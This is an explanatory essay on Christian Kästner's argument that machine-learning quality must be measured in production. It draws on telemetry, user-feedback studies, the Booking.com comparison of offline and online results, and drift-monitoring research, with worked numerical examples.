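# Christian Kästner on judging machine-learning quality in production

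## Why Kästner says a test score is not enough

In machine learning, a program called a model derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Developers commonly judge a model by its score on stored examples, such as the share of medical scans it classifies correctly. Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this score cannot show whether a model works for the people who use it, and that developers must also measure quality in production, meaning in the live system with real users and real inputs. He makes this argument in *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), a textbook published by MIT Press and also available online under a Creative Commons licence. The book accompanies a Carnegie Mellon course of the same name, which he taught with Sherry Wu in fall 2024. The slides for their lecture *Testing in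 Production* (2024) cover much of the same material.

### What a test score measures

Offline evaluation means measuring a model on stored, labelled data before its release. One of Kästner's recurring examples is a model that looks for cancer in scans. A team gathers scans for which it already knows the correct diagnosis, called the ground truth. It trains the model on some of these scans and counts how often the model gets the rest right.

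Teams hold back some data because models can overfit. A model with enough freedom can memorise its training examples, score perfectly on them and be useless on a new patient. Careful teams therefore split their data into training data, validation data for comparing settings, and test data, which they ideally use once, at the end.

The final score estimates performance on more data from the same pool. It relies on an assumption statisticians call "independent and identically distributed", which means that training and test cases are drawn independently from one population, and that this population matches the one the model will be used on. Kästner lists six ways offline scores come out too high, and most of them violate some part of this assumption.

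Leakage is the easiest to show with numbers. Yang, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and Kästner published a small demonstration in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), which Kästner reprints. A program fills 200 rows and 10,000 columns with random numbers and gives each row one of two labels at random. The columns can't predict the labels, so a sound test should report an accuracy of about 50 percent. But the program selects the 25 columns that best match the labels before it separates training rows from test rows. Among 10,000 random columns, a few will match the labels by luck in both sets of rows, so the reported accuracy is 76 percent.

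Related records cause a similar problem. If a random split puts one patient's scans in both the training and test sets, the model may learn to recognise the patient. Keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set prevents this. With data that run over time, such as prices, the team has to train on the earlier part and test on the later part, because future values aren't available in production.

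A test score also becomes less reliable as a team reuses the test data. Suppose twenty candidate models are each right 80 percent of the time, and a team scores all of them on the same 500 cases. By chance, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the models err independently of one another, the best of the twenty will score around 83 percent, three points above its true accuracy. Kästner compares this to what happens on a larger scale when a whole research community works on one benchmark.

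A careful team can avoid all of these faults without releasing anything. A harder problem is a pool of data that never resembled the users' inputs. Kästner opens his book with a fictional start-up whose founder, Sidney, has beaten the best published speech-recognition models on academic test data. Paying customers then upload noisier recordings. One complains that medical diagnoses are transcribed wrongly and with high confidence, and another that transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular are barely intelligible. An average over a test set can hide the second failure if the set includes few such speakers. Even a pool that matched users' inputs at launch may stop matching them because of data drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives.

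### Production data as test data

Kästner therefore treats what happens in production as the test. He calls production data "the ultimate unseen and representative test data". The data are unseen because they did not exist when the team trained the model, so they could not have leaked into its training, and they are representative because they come from the use the team wants to know about.

The claim is sound for a product's current use, and Kästner himself limits it to how well the model has done in production so far. It does not cover future customers or those who left after a bad transcript. Another drawback is that production data mostly lack the correct answers that come with stored test data, so the team has to find out some other way whether a prediction was correct. That usually takes telemetry, which is data collected automatically about how a running system behaves and how people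 use it.

Kästner still supports offline testing. In his chapter *Quality Assurance Basics*, he writes that testing in production "typically complements" it. A controlled environment makes a test repeatable and keeps faulty code away from the live database. In the later chapter on production, he advises developers to try a change offline before they expose anyone to it. His disagreement with ordinary practice is therefore fairly narrow and concerns what a team can conclude from a good offline score.

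Software makers were using customers as testers long before machine learning, and Kästner presents his proposal as the latest stage of that history. Companies used to recruit volunteers for beta tests, trials of a nearly finished product. Windows 95 had fifty thousand beta testers, many of whom paid $20 to take part. Once computers were online, programs began to send crash reports to their makers, and Microsoft received so many that it funded research into sorting them automatically. Programs later began to report ordinary use too, such as which features people opened and how long they stayed on a screen. When software moved to the web, companies could get much of this information from their own server logs.

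Companies moved easily from watching users to experimenting on them. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. A canary release goes first to a few users, and the company widens or withdraws it depending on the telemetry. Netflix went further and deliberately shut down its own servers to see whether viewers' streams would keep playing, a practice known as chaos engineering. At each stage, feedback became faster and richer, but users had less choice about giving it. Beta testers had signed up and expected faults, whereas most people in an A/B test do not know they are in one.

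### Model quality and system quality

Kästner's chapter on production uses an invented but ordinary product as its running example. A video-call company that is not the market leader wants to add automatic meeting minutes because its competitors are announcing them. Its product already transcribes speech, and a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, would turn the transcript into a list of topics, decisions and action items. Later versions might match the discussion to the agenda, record who argued for what, schedule follow-up meetings and file the action items in a ticketing system.

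Offline evaluation is awkward for meeting minutes because there is no single correct version, so someone has to decide what counts as good enough. The idea that training and test data come from a common pool is also less clear here. Kästner remarks that these models have trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would lie outside their training data.

Suppose the company solves all that and establishes that 95 percent of the action items are right. That figure measures model quality, which is how often or how closely a model's predictions are right. System quality is how well the whole product serves its users and its owner's goals. To judge that, the company would look at subscriptions, the number of calls, or whether users return. For a measure closer to the feature, it could look at how many people switch the minutes on and still read them after the first try. Kästner holds that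 offline evaluation can measure none of these well, and that user studies can at most approximate satisfaction.

The two qualities are also hard to measure for different reasons. Subscriptions are easy to count, but a better summary may take weeks or months to affect them, and many other changes will have affected them by then. Whether a particular action item was right is a much more specific question, and sales figures can't be used to answer it.

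A model can lower system quality while its accuracy stays the same. In an experiment, the travel site Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages and found that about 30 percent more delay reduced conversion, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5 percent. Larger models tend to be slower, so a team that enlarges its model to gain a little accuracy may lose bookings overall.

### The Booking.com comparison

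That experiment comes from *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019), which Wu and Kästner teach as their main evidence that a better model does not always make a better system. The three researchers worked at Booking.com, where teams judge a new model by a randomised controlled trial. Some users get the new model, others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups on a business measure such as conversion.

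The paper compared the results of such trials with offline scores. Each data point pairs a model that had already succeeded in a trial with a newer model meant to replace it. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of Japanese slides that reproduces part of the text, shows that a point's horizontal position is the relative change in the offline score and its vertical position is the relative change in the business measure during the trial. For classifiers, the offline score was ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For rankers, it was mean reciprocal rank, in which a right answer counts 1 in first place, one half in second, one third in third, and so on.

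The points did not rise from left to right, as they would have if offline gains carried over into business gains. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article on the paper, reports a Pearson correlation of −0.1 across 23 classifiers and rankers. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Fisher's transformation, the standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a correlation, converts the correlation *r* into *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which here is −0.100. With 23 pairs, the standard error of *z* is 1/√(23 − 3), or 0.224, and 1.645 standard errors on either side give a 90 percent interval from −0.468 to 0.267. Converted back, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.26. The data are therefore evidence against a strong positive link, but they cannot distinguish a weak positive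 link from none, or from a moderately negative one. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, at the usual 5 percent threshold, would have required about 85 pairs.

There are other reasons to expect a low correlation even if offline scores are informative. Trials measure business effects with noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The sample also pools different tasks. And if teams sensibly run trials only of models that already did well offline, the chart leaves out the poor models that would have shown the value of the offline score. The lecture slides say that the company "observed no correlation", which is true of the sample, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding about offline evaluation in general. The paper's heading is more modest, calling offline performance "just a health check". According to Data Science Central, the paper also warns that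 its lessons may not fully apply to other companies.

They suggest four explanations, which the slides rightly mark as hypotheses:

- The business value may be saturated, so that a better model has little left to gain.
- The old and new models may agree on most users, which leaves few people who could notice a difference. Motohashi works through a case: the old model is right 80 percent of the time, and the new one halves its errors but adds new errors on 5 percent of cases. Accuracy rises to 85 percent, yet the models differ on only about 15 percent of cases.
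- The model may be too good at a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for the quality one cares about. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the user's screen. Users clicked, presumably to compare them, and then struggled to choose, which hurt bookings.
- Very accurate predictions may unsettle people, an effect the authors call the uncanny valley.

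Under either form of saturation, the offline score correctly shows that the new model is better, but the benefit is small or hard to detect. The hotel case supports Kästner's argument more strongly, because the model improved on its offline measure and the product got worse. The paper does not establish how often each of these happened.

Airbnb, which has a similar business, reports a more useful offline score. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) describes a search model scored on how high it ranks the listing that a guest books and does not cancel. The team regards an offline gain of 0.3 percent as a promising sign of a statistically significant rise in bookings. This is the team's rule of thumb rather than the result of a correlation study, and they still run the A/B test. But their offline score is based on completed bookings, which are very close to what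 the company wants, whereas the Booking.com hotel model was optimized for clicks. Much of the gap between model quality and system quality may depend on which outcome the offline score measures.

### What practitioners reported

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Kästner co-wrote, bears on whether teams measure quality in production. It combined 50 studies that had interviewed or surveyed practitioners, with 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses in total. The search stopped at 2022, so the review covers practice from before most of today's language-model products existed.

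Nineteen of the 50 studies reported difficulty testing models, often because nobody could say how many mistakes, or which ones, were acceptable. In 17, practitioners struggled to connect business goals with a measure of model performance. Fifteen reported that teams valued monitoring and planning for change but mostly turned to them only after launch. Seven described poor support for detecting mismatches between training and production data, and five reported that teams considered testing and monitoring in production important but often did not do them.

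These counts show how many studies mention a problem, which is little help in estimating the share of teams that had it. Many of the studies were about something else, so their not mentioning a problem is weak evidence that it was absent. Nahar and colleagues were surprised to find so little concern about quality beyond the model. They suggest that practitioners may not find testing beyond the model hard, or that most organisations were not yet mature enough to think about it. The practitioners who did raise testing in production found it slow, because meaningful results required long observation. They also found it hard to design a measure for a live system, where the numbers depend on users' behaviour and the rest of the product as well as on the model.

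## Telemetry: finding out whether predictions were right

Because production data rarely come with correct answers, the video-call company cannot tell from its logs whether the people in a meeting agreed that Anna would send the budget by Friday. Kästner describes several ways to collect telemetry that a team can use to determine, or more often estimate, how many predictions were right. The methods differ in cost, delay and the mistakes they miss, and he thinks none of them suits every product.

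### Ways to get at the answer

If a model predicts the future, the team can store the prediction and wait to see whether it was right. The team can check a weather forecast the next day with almost no effort, so it can check every forecast, not just a sample. This works as long as the prediction doesn't change the outcome. For a model that estimates house prices, the eventual sale provides an accurate answer, but the house may not sell for years, or ever. For a cancer prognosis, the patient's medical record eventually shows what happened, and follow-up tests can shorten the wait. But doctors tend to order such tests when something looks suspicious, so false alarms may come to light sooner than missed cancers. Waiting does little to help the team check meeting minutes, because the meeting is already over.

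The company can instead pay people to check. The team that marked action items in transcripts for training can do the same for a random sample of last week's meetings. If 450 of 500 sampled action items are right, accuracy is 90 percent, give or take about 2.6 points at 95 percent confidence. This measures accuracy directly, and the result is ready as soon as the checking is done. But checkers have to read whole transcripts to find action items the model missed, the company has to pay them again for every new figure, and strangers read private meetings. Expert valuations of a sample of houses would be very expensive.

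People who attended the meeting already know what it decided, so the company could ask them whether the summary is right. Kästner suggests that a heavily used product may need to ask about only one prediction in ten thousand. With two million summaries a week, the company would ask 200 questions. If a quarter of the users reply, the 50 answers would estimate a rate near 80 percent only to within about 11 percentage points, and people who reply may differ from people who don't. Asking also interrupts users, and it doesn't work when they can't judge the answer, such as when a patient is asked whether a scan was read correctly.

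A complaint button is less intrusive. Users might mark a summary as "inaccurate", "too long" or "not useful", and the reports would arrive quickly and cost little. The company would learn only the rate of reported problems, because it would hear nothing about good summaries or about errors that users missed or didn't bother to report. Complaints work better for a profanity filter on a blog platform, where both kinds of mistake annoy somebody, since authors lose harmless comments and readers see abuse that the filter missed.

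Corrections provide more information, because a user who deletes an irrelevant passage or adds a missing action item before sharing the minutes shows where the model went wrong and often what it should have written. But an unedited summary may still be wrong, and an edit may have nothing to do with an error, as when someone adds notes about a conversation after the meeting. Even expert corrections are ambiguous. Kästner writes that the rate at which radiologists overrule a cancer model gives some notion of its accuracy "(or trust)". A radiologist who has come to rely on the model will overrule it less often, whether or not it has improved.

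Finally, a team can watch what people do next. Someone who stops sharing the automatic minutes and writes their own may be unhappy with them. If action items appear on screen during the call, a speaker who repeats one in different words probably saw it recorded wrongly. These signals come quickly and at almost no extra cost from every user, but they are weak evidence, since people also stop sharing minutes when a project ends. (Before a release, a team can run a model silently and compare its output with what people do, a method called shadow execution.)

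### Building a correction rate

Most of these signals are proxy measures, so a team needs to be clear about what it is computing. Kästner defines a measure in three steps.

The first step, which he calls the *measure*, describes the quality of interest or its proxy. For the minutes, this could be the share of summaries that users correct within an hour.

*Data collection* covers what the system records and how, including any sampling or anonymising. The web editor could send the server each change and the ID of the summary it belongs to. The server would also need to log which version of the model wrote that summary. *Testing in Production* lists tying feedback to one component and version among the engineering challenges. This is a challenge for the minutes because a wrong name may come from the speech recogniser and not from the model that wrote the summary.

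*Operationalization* is the calculation that turns those records into a number. The team has to separate repairs from additions. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is probably a repair, but a new paragraph could be either a decision the summary missed or a private note, and the team would need the transcript to tell which. The team must also choose a denominator. Users don't correct summaries they never open, so a correction rate based on all summaries will be lower than one based on those that users read.

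The correction rate can differ from the share of outputs that are wrong, and it can rise even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 200 of them are wrong. Users fix 40 percent of the wrong summaries (80) and also edit 5 percent of the good ones (40), so the correction rate is 12 percent, although 20 percent of the summaries are wrong. The company then releases an easier editor. Users now fix 70 percent of the wrong summaries (140) and still edit 40 good ones, which raises the correction rate to 18 percent.

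In general, if *e* is the share of summaries that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong ones that users fix, and *a* the share of good ones that they edit anyway, the correction rate is *ef* + (1 − *e*)*a*. Now suppose that a better model halves the errors, from 20 to 10 percent, while users behave as before:

| | 20 percent of summaries wrong | 10 percent of summaries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old editor | 12 percent corrected | 8.5 percent corrected |
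| New editor | 18 percent corrected | 11.5 percent corrected |

With either editor, the better model has the lower correction rate. But if the company released the better model and the new editor together, the rate would fall from 12 to 11.5 percent, and the team might conclude that the model had hardly improved.

Kästner makes the same distinction. He says such measures often can't be compared with accuracy on labelled test data, but are usually good enough for comparing models in the same production environment and for following trends. He illustrates this with a chart of how often users modify transcripts, with one line for each of five user groups. The level of the lines means little by itself. But when one line jumps and the other four stay flat, the team knows something changed for that group and can look for the cause.

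"The same environment" has to include user behaviour, which the model itself affects. Suppose a new model is wrong just as often, but its mistakes are more plausible and users fix only 20 percent of them. The rate falls to 8 percent, an apparent improvement of a third. A side-by-side comparison in the same editor would not reveal the problem, but a labelled sample would. Once the team has estimated *f* and *a* from the sample, it can calculate the true error share, which for the old editor and model is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05), or 20 percent. It would need a fresh sample whenever a new model or editor might have changed users' habits.

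### What users of chatbots reveal

How many mistakes users let pass without comment depends on the product. Much of the recent evidence comes from chatbots. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from April 2023 to May 2024. The people in it got free access to ChatGPT in return for releasing their conversations. Language models tagged each turn for signals such as a user's frustration or the chatbot's admission of an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a report of those tags whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had given any sign of the failure.

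This method classified 62,557 conversations as failures. In 79 percent of them the user gave no visible sign of a problem, in 12 percent the failure was visible, and 9 percent were mixed. A company that relied on complaints and explicit corrections would have missed most of the failures.

The 79 percent depends heavily on users who left without responding to the answer. In 63 percent of all conversations, the user wrote only one message. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50 percent. The 79 percent is the better guide to what a monitoring system would miss, while the 50 percent better reflects how people behave if they stay. Both figures depend on a model's judgment of what counts as a failure. A second model agreed with the first in 94 percent of cases, so the two applied the definitions similarly, but users might still have disagreed with them.

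Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is more informative than the invisibility, because no user saw the new answers and could have objected. A more useful result for telemetry is that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often spot a mistake. A company that compared complaint rates between programmers and novelists would partly be measuring how easily each group notices errors.

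Users give feedback through buttons even less often than through conversation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. A language model detected praise or annoyance in about 8 percent of the developers' next messages, and its labels matched human ones in 75 percent of a hand-checked sample. Developers whose messages were more positive were slightly more likely to come back in the following weeks, with a correlation of 0.15. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that these signals measure perception. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

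Sparse ratings would be less of a problem if the users who gave them were typical. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1 percent of them leave a rating, while 6 percent of the 200 dissatisfied users do. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down, so satisfaction appears to be 40 percent when it is actually 80 percent. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this kind of bias on a public set of prompts, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. As they increased the bias in who responded, the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points.

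Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by how common they are. Its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Without those figures, similar methods were off by 22 to 33 points, because a good product whose dissatisfied users click more readily can produce the same counts as a worse product whose satisfied and dissatisfied users click equally readily. Morandi and Viswanathan believe that a company can infer the missing figures from its feedback channel. That seems optimistic, since the balance of clicks depends on quality as well as on users' readiness to click. Labelling a small random sample would be safer.

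Companies' own researchers treat ratings with similar caution. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that about 75 percent of ratings were positive in October and November 2024. Because the raters selected themselves, the paper warns against comparing absolute rates in this sample with those in general traffic, but it treats trends over time as informative. This is very close to Kästner's position. Mostly positive ratings can still be biased toward dissatisfied users. If 95 percent of all users were satisfied, for example, 75 percent would be far too low. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, also relied mainly on other measures of success because of self-selection, although the thumbs ratings showed similar patterns.

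Another weakness of written feedback is that it often concerns something other than correctness. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, and nearly all of it was negative. In one larger collection, much of the praise came from people encouraging the chatbot to break its safety rules. When the researchers had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers, giving it the user's criticism did not reliably produce a better answer than having it start afresh.

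Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that last finding and attribute it to the automatic judges that compare the answers. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 42.7 percent of the errors without feedback and 77.9 percent with it, while a large model fixed 86.3 and 95.6 percent. When the large model fixed an error only with feedback, the judge preferred the fixed version just 54.6 percent of the time. The model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was probably clearer than most users' complaints. Given real complaints, the large model resolved 89 percent of issues, compared with 70 percent without them, but human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts.

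In the same paper, only 47.9 percent of the real negative feedback concerned something that should change for everybody who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. This smaller result may matter more to a team counting complaints, because a complaint can help improve an answer without being evidence that the model made a mistake.

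### What a company can collect

A company can get more feedback from users by changing the interface. Kästner notes that if the minutes arrive by email, the company can do little more than attach a survey and a link for complaints. If they open in a web editor that links each passage to the recording, users can proofread them easily, and the company can log the corrections. A photo site might award points for correcting friends' names. Wu and Kästner's slides show a transcript editor that highlights words with low confidence scores. The highlighting should bring in more corrections, but it also draws attention away from mistakes with high scores, such as the wrong diagnoses in Sidney's transcripts. As the invented case showed, any such redesign also means that new figures can't be compared with earlier ones.

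The volume of data also limits telemetry. Storing every video call would be expensive, so a company may keep only a sample or extracted features, and delete old records after, say, two months. A plain random sample can include too few cases from small but important groups. If speakers of some dialect take part in 1 percent of meetings, 500 sampled summaries will include about five from their meetings. The team can sample 100 from that group instead, provided it weights them by the group's true share when it computes the overall rate. How much data a company can collect also depends on where the software runs. Video calls pass through the company's servers anyway, but a dashcam that detects dangerous driving is unlikely to upload all its footage.

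Privacy concerns may rule out even data that would be accurate and easy to collect. A log of edits to meeting minutes contains parts of private conversations, and Kästner thinks a company might reasonably decide not to keep one. Amazon has repeatedly received bad press because its privacy policy lets it store voice recordings from Alexa devices. Zoom changed its policies so it could train models on customers' data, then withdrew the changes after a public backlash. Some companies keep the data on users' devices and send back only anonymous totals, but then the company can't examine a puzzling correction to see what went wrong.

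Closer observation does not always improve accuracy much either. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and tracked their gaze through their webcams while they read a chatbot's answers. A model predicted which answers people preferred with 64 percent accuracy when it used these signals, up from 55 percent without them. Privacy rules can also determine which biased sample a researcher gets. *Who's in Charge?* used rated conversations to study change over time because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

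## Drift and feedback loops: noticing when a model no longer fits

Many teams watch a model's inputs for signs that the model no longer fits its users, because every prediction has an input but most never get a label, a complaint or a correction. Kästner explains how to do this in his chapter on data quality. The method gives early warning of some problems, but it misses others completely and raises many false alarms.

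### Three kinds of drift

The cases a model handles in production follow the distribution P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), where X is the model's input and Y is the right answer. Data drift is a change in P(X), which is how often each input occurs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

In *Data Quality*, the fall 2025 version of the course lecture, Kästner and Vasilescu (2025) use customers in face masks as their example of data drift. A face-recognition model from before the pandemic was trained on few covered faces, but a masked customer was still the same person. The book's example is a self-checkout camera that recognises ordinary cucumbers but fails on a local farmer's heirloom variety. In both cases the old training examples are still correct, so the team mainly needs to add new ones.

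Card fraud is the lecture's example of concept drift. Criminals learn to imitate harmless purchases, so the kind of transaction that was rightly approved last year may be fraudulent today. Kästner also describes a model that predicts cucumber sales from the month. When a fad diet raises winter demand, the correct prediction for January is suddenly higher.

Kästner explains that concept drift often comes from a factor that isn't among the model's inputs. The line between the two kinds of drift therefore depends partly on which inputs the team chose. He suggests adding such factors as inputs when a team can anticipate the change. If the team adds the diet's popularity, the next fad is a change in P(X), which the model can handle if its training data covered an earlier fad.

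Schema drift is a change in the format or meaning of the data, usually because someone altered another part of the system. After a software update, a shop's tills might record weights in kilograms instead of pounds, and sales would appear to fall by about half. Software can check incoming data against a schema, a written description of the expected fields, types and ranges. This catches a missing column but not the change of units, because 0.9 is as valid a weight as 2.0.

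Kästner and Vasilescu warn that people often use "drift" for any decline in a model. The cause of the decline matters because it determines the repair. According to the speaker notes in an earlier version of *Data Quality*, concept drift calls for new training data or new labels on the old data, while data drift calls for new data. After an upstream change, the team has to fix the pipeline and then retrain. A shop that only retrained would train its model on a mixture of pounds and kilograms.

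### From comparison to repair

Suppose the video-call company trained its minutes model mostly on short meetings and wants to know whether customers' meetings are getting longer. It first needs data to compare them with, and Kästner suggests either the training data or past production data. Comparing with the training data shows whether the model is handling meetings unlike those it was trained on. Comparing with last week is better at showing sudden changes, but it can miss a slow drift because each week looks much like the one before.

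The company then compares the distributions. Simple measures look at the mean and variance, and more sophisticated ones, such as the Wasserstein distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, look at the whole distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the values in one distribution to obtain the other. Here are two invented weeks:

| | Reference | Week A | Week B |
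|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute meetings | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 60-minute meetings | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| 90-minute meetings | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean length | 45 min | 54 min | 45 min |
| Wasserstein distance from reference | 0 | 9 min | 6 min |

The distance for week A comes from the change in cumulative shares. The share of meetings lasting up to 30 minutes fell from 60 to 40 percent, a gap of 0.2, and the share lasting up to 60 minutes fell from 90 to 80 percent, a gap of 0.1. Each gap extends over 30 minutes, so the distance is 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 minutes. In week B, twice as many meetings last 90 minutes but the mean is unchanged, so an alert on the mean would have missed the shift.

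Next, the company has to decide which distance should trigger an alert, which Kästner regards as the main practical difficulty. One reasonable approach is to calculate the distances between ordinary past weeks. If those distances stayed below 2 minutes, an alert at 4 minutes would rarely go off by chance.

The lecture mentions the t-test, but a significance test would give the company little help in deciding whether to act. The company summarises two million meetings a week, and with this much data almost any two weeks differ significantly. Meeting lengths in the reference period have a standard deviation of about 20 minutes, so the difference between two weekly means has a standard error of 20 × √(2/2,000,000) minutes, or 1.2 seconds. If the average meeting became four seconds longer, the t-statistic would be about 3.3 and the p-value about 0.001.

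When an alert goes off, someone has to investigate. Splitting the data by feature or by group of users may show where the change is. An abrupt jump is a sign of schema drift. Kästner and Vasilescu also suggest relabelling old training data. If people now give different labels, the concept has changed, and if the labels stay the same, data drift is more likely.

The usual fix is to retrain the model regularly on recent data. Accuracy then declines slowly between updates and jumps back up with each new model. A team can also prepare for changes it expects, for example by adding pictures of heirloom vegetables to the training data before the shop sells them, or blurred pictures in case the cameras get worse.

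Retraining can fail without anyone noticing. Kästner imagines a grocery delivery business that trains a new model every day. A software update breaks the program that extracts recent orders, so the business keeps training on the same old data. Every run succeeds, and the daily offline accuracy report looks stable because the test data are old too.

### What a comparison of inputs can't show

The distance between two sets of inputs does not measure how much a model's accuracy has dropped. If the minutes model is right 95 percent of the time for meetings of any length, its accuracy stays at 95 percent in Week A. If it is right only 80 percent of the time for 90-minute meetings and 95 percent of the time for other meetings, its overall accuracy falls from 93.5 to 92 percent. The distance is 9 minutes in both cases, so the company gets the same alert. It would also get an alert if meetings became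 much shorter, even though accuracy would rise in the second case.

With concept drift, the distance between old and new inputs may be zero while the model gets worse. Every year has one January, so comparing the distribution of months could not reveal the cucumber diet, however low the team set its threshold. Kästner says the team needs telemetry on how often predictions are wrong, because monitoring inputs or outputs is not enough. If accuracy falls while the inputs stay the same, he considers concept drift a likely cause. This is a good first guess, but a proxy measure can also change for other reasons, as the correction rate did when the company released an easier editor.

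### Checks that need no ground truth

A team can sometimes detect a wrong prediction without knowing the right one, because two pieces of information contradict each other. For example, a shop can't sell more bananas than it bought. An autonomous train might look for obstacles with both a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the two disagree about whether the track is clear, one of them is wrong.

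The rate at which the two sensors disagree sets a lower limit on the sum of their error rates. If they have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, disagree in a share *d* of cases and are both wrong in a share *b*, then *e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*. If they disagree 3 percent of the time, their error rates add up to at least 3 percent. But the team can't observe *b*. If fog blinds both sensors, both will report a clear track. Kästner makes this point about redundancy in general, and adds that even separately built models often have similar problems if they were trained on the same data.

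Kang, Raghavan and colleagues turned such checks into a general method in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). A model assertion is a small function that examines a model's inputs and outputs and flags a possible error, for instance when an object in a video rapidly changes from one class to another. They tested the method on four tasks with video, lidar and heart-monitor data, and found errors that the models had made with high confidence. Monitoring for a rise in low-confidence predictions, another common signal of drift, would have missed those errors.

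The video-call company could also write assertions. An action item shouldn't have a deadline before the meeting or belong to someone nobody mentioned. These checks would work on every summary from the first day, but they'd miss a plausible action item that nobody agreed to.

### What engineers say about alarms

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the best-known account of drift alarms in practice, Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production. The study predates most products built on large language models. The most common complaint was about false alarms, meaning alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. Engineers often put alerts on every input and output column. If a team watches 100 columns, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm on any day, the team will get at least one on 63 percent of days.

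One engineer guessed that 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action. Teams grew tired of alerts and silenced them, at the risk of missing a real decline. Another engineer said the hard part was setting the thresholds, which nobody knew how to do, rather than building the infrastructure for alerts. This is consistent with what Kästner says about thresholds.

The engineers were much less worried than he is about gradual drift, because they retrained often. One could not think of a time it had caused a problem. They worried more about missing or corrupted data, which input checks are well suited to catching. But frequent retraining only helps with fresh labels, and some engineers had to set up labelling teams to get them. One whose labels arrived at least two weeks late had "no idea" how well the models performed on live data. It's hard to know how much gradual drift such a team would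 have noticed.

In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, a survey with 188 responses from 25 countries, Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024) report that many models in production were not monitored at all. Teams that did monitor their models mainly watched inputs, outputs and decisions. Respondents also had trouble choosing metrics and often had to build their own tools.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes telling real failures from benign changes as inherently ambiguous. It cites a survey in which 77 percent of respondents had either no monitoring tools or custom-built ones, but that figure doesn't separate teams with no monitoring tools from teams that may have built good ones.

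Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. Some had set up automatic alerts, such as one for a drop in the number of insurance claims that a system approved on its own. They considered these alerts insufficient and still compared predictions with those of previous weeks by eye. Two had tested models before release on data that shifted from week to week, to see how drift would affect the predictions. One practitioner recalled a change to a database query that nearly cost the company millions of euros. The developers had deliberately not told the operations team about the change, to save time on coordination, and nothing crashed. The company added alerts afterwards.

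It is also unclear how well the available tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of those gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence came from vendors. If Kästner is right that offline results don't show how a model will perform in production, the same doubt applies to most of these monitoring tools.

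### When predictions change the outcome

The changes described so far happen independently of the model. In a feedback loop, the model's outputs change the world or the data later used to train or test it. Kästner gives the example of a model that forecasts airfares. If it predicts that fares will rise, more people may buy now, which raises fares further.

A forecast that changes the outcome can distort the simplest way of getting ground truth, which is to wait and see. Suppose a fare would have stayed at $100, but the model forecasts $110. Travellers hurry to book, which pushes the fare up to $106. The team measures an error of $4, although the forecast was $10 away from what would have happened without it. If travellers had pushed the fare to $110, the measured error would have been zero.

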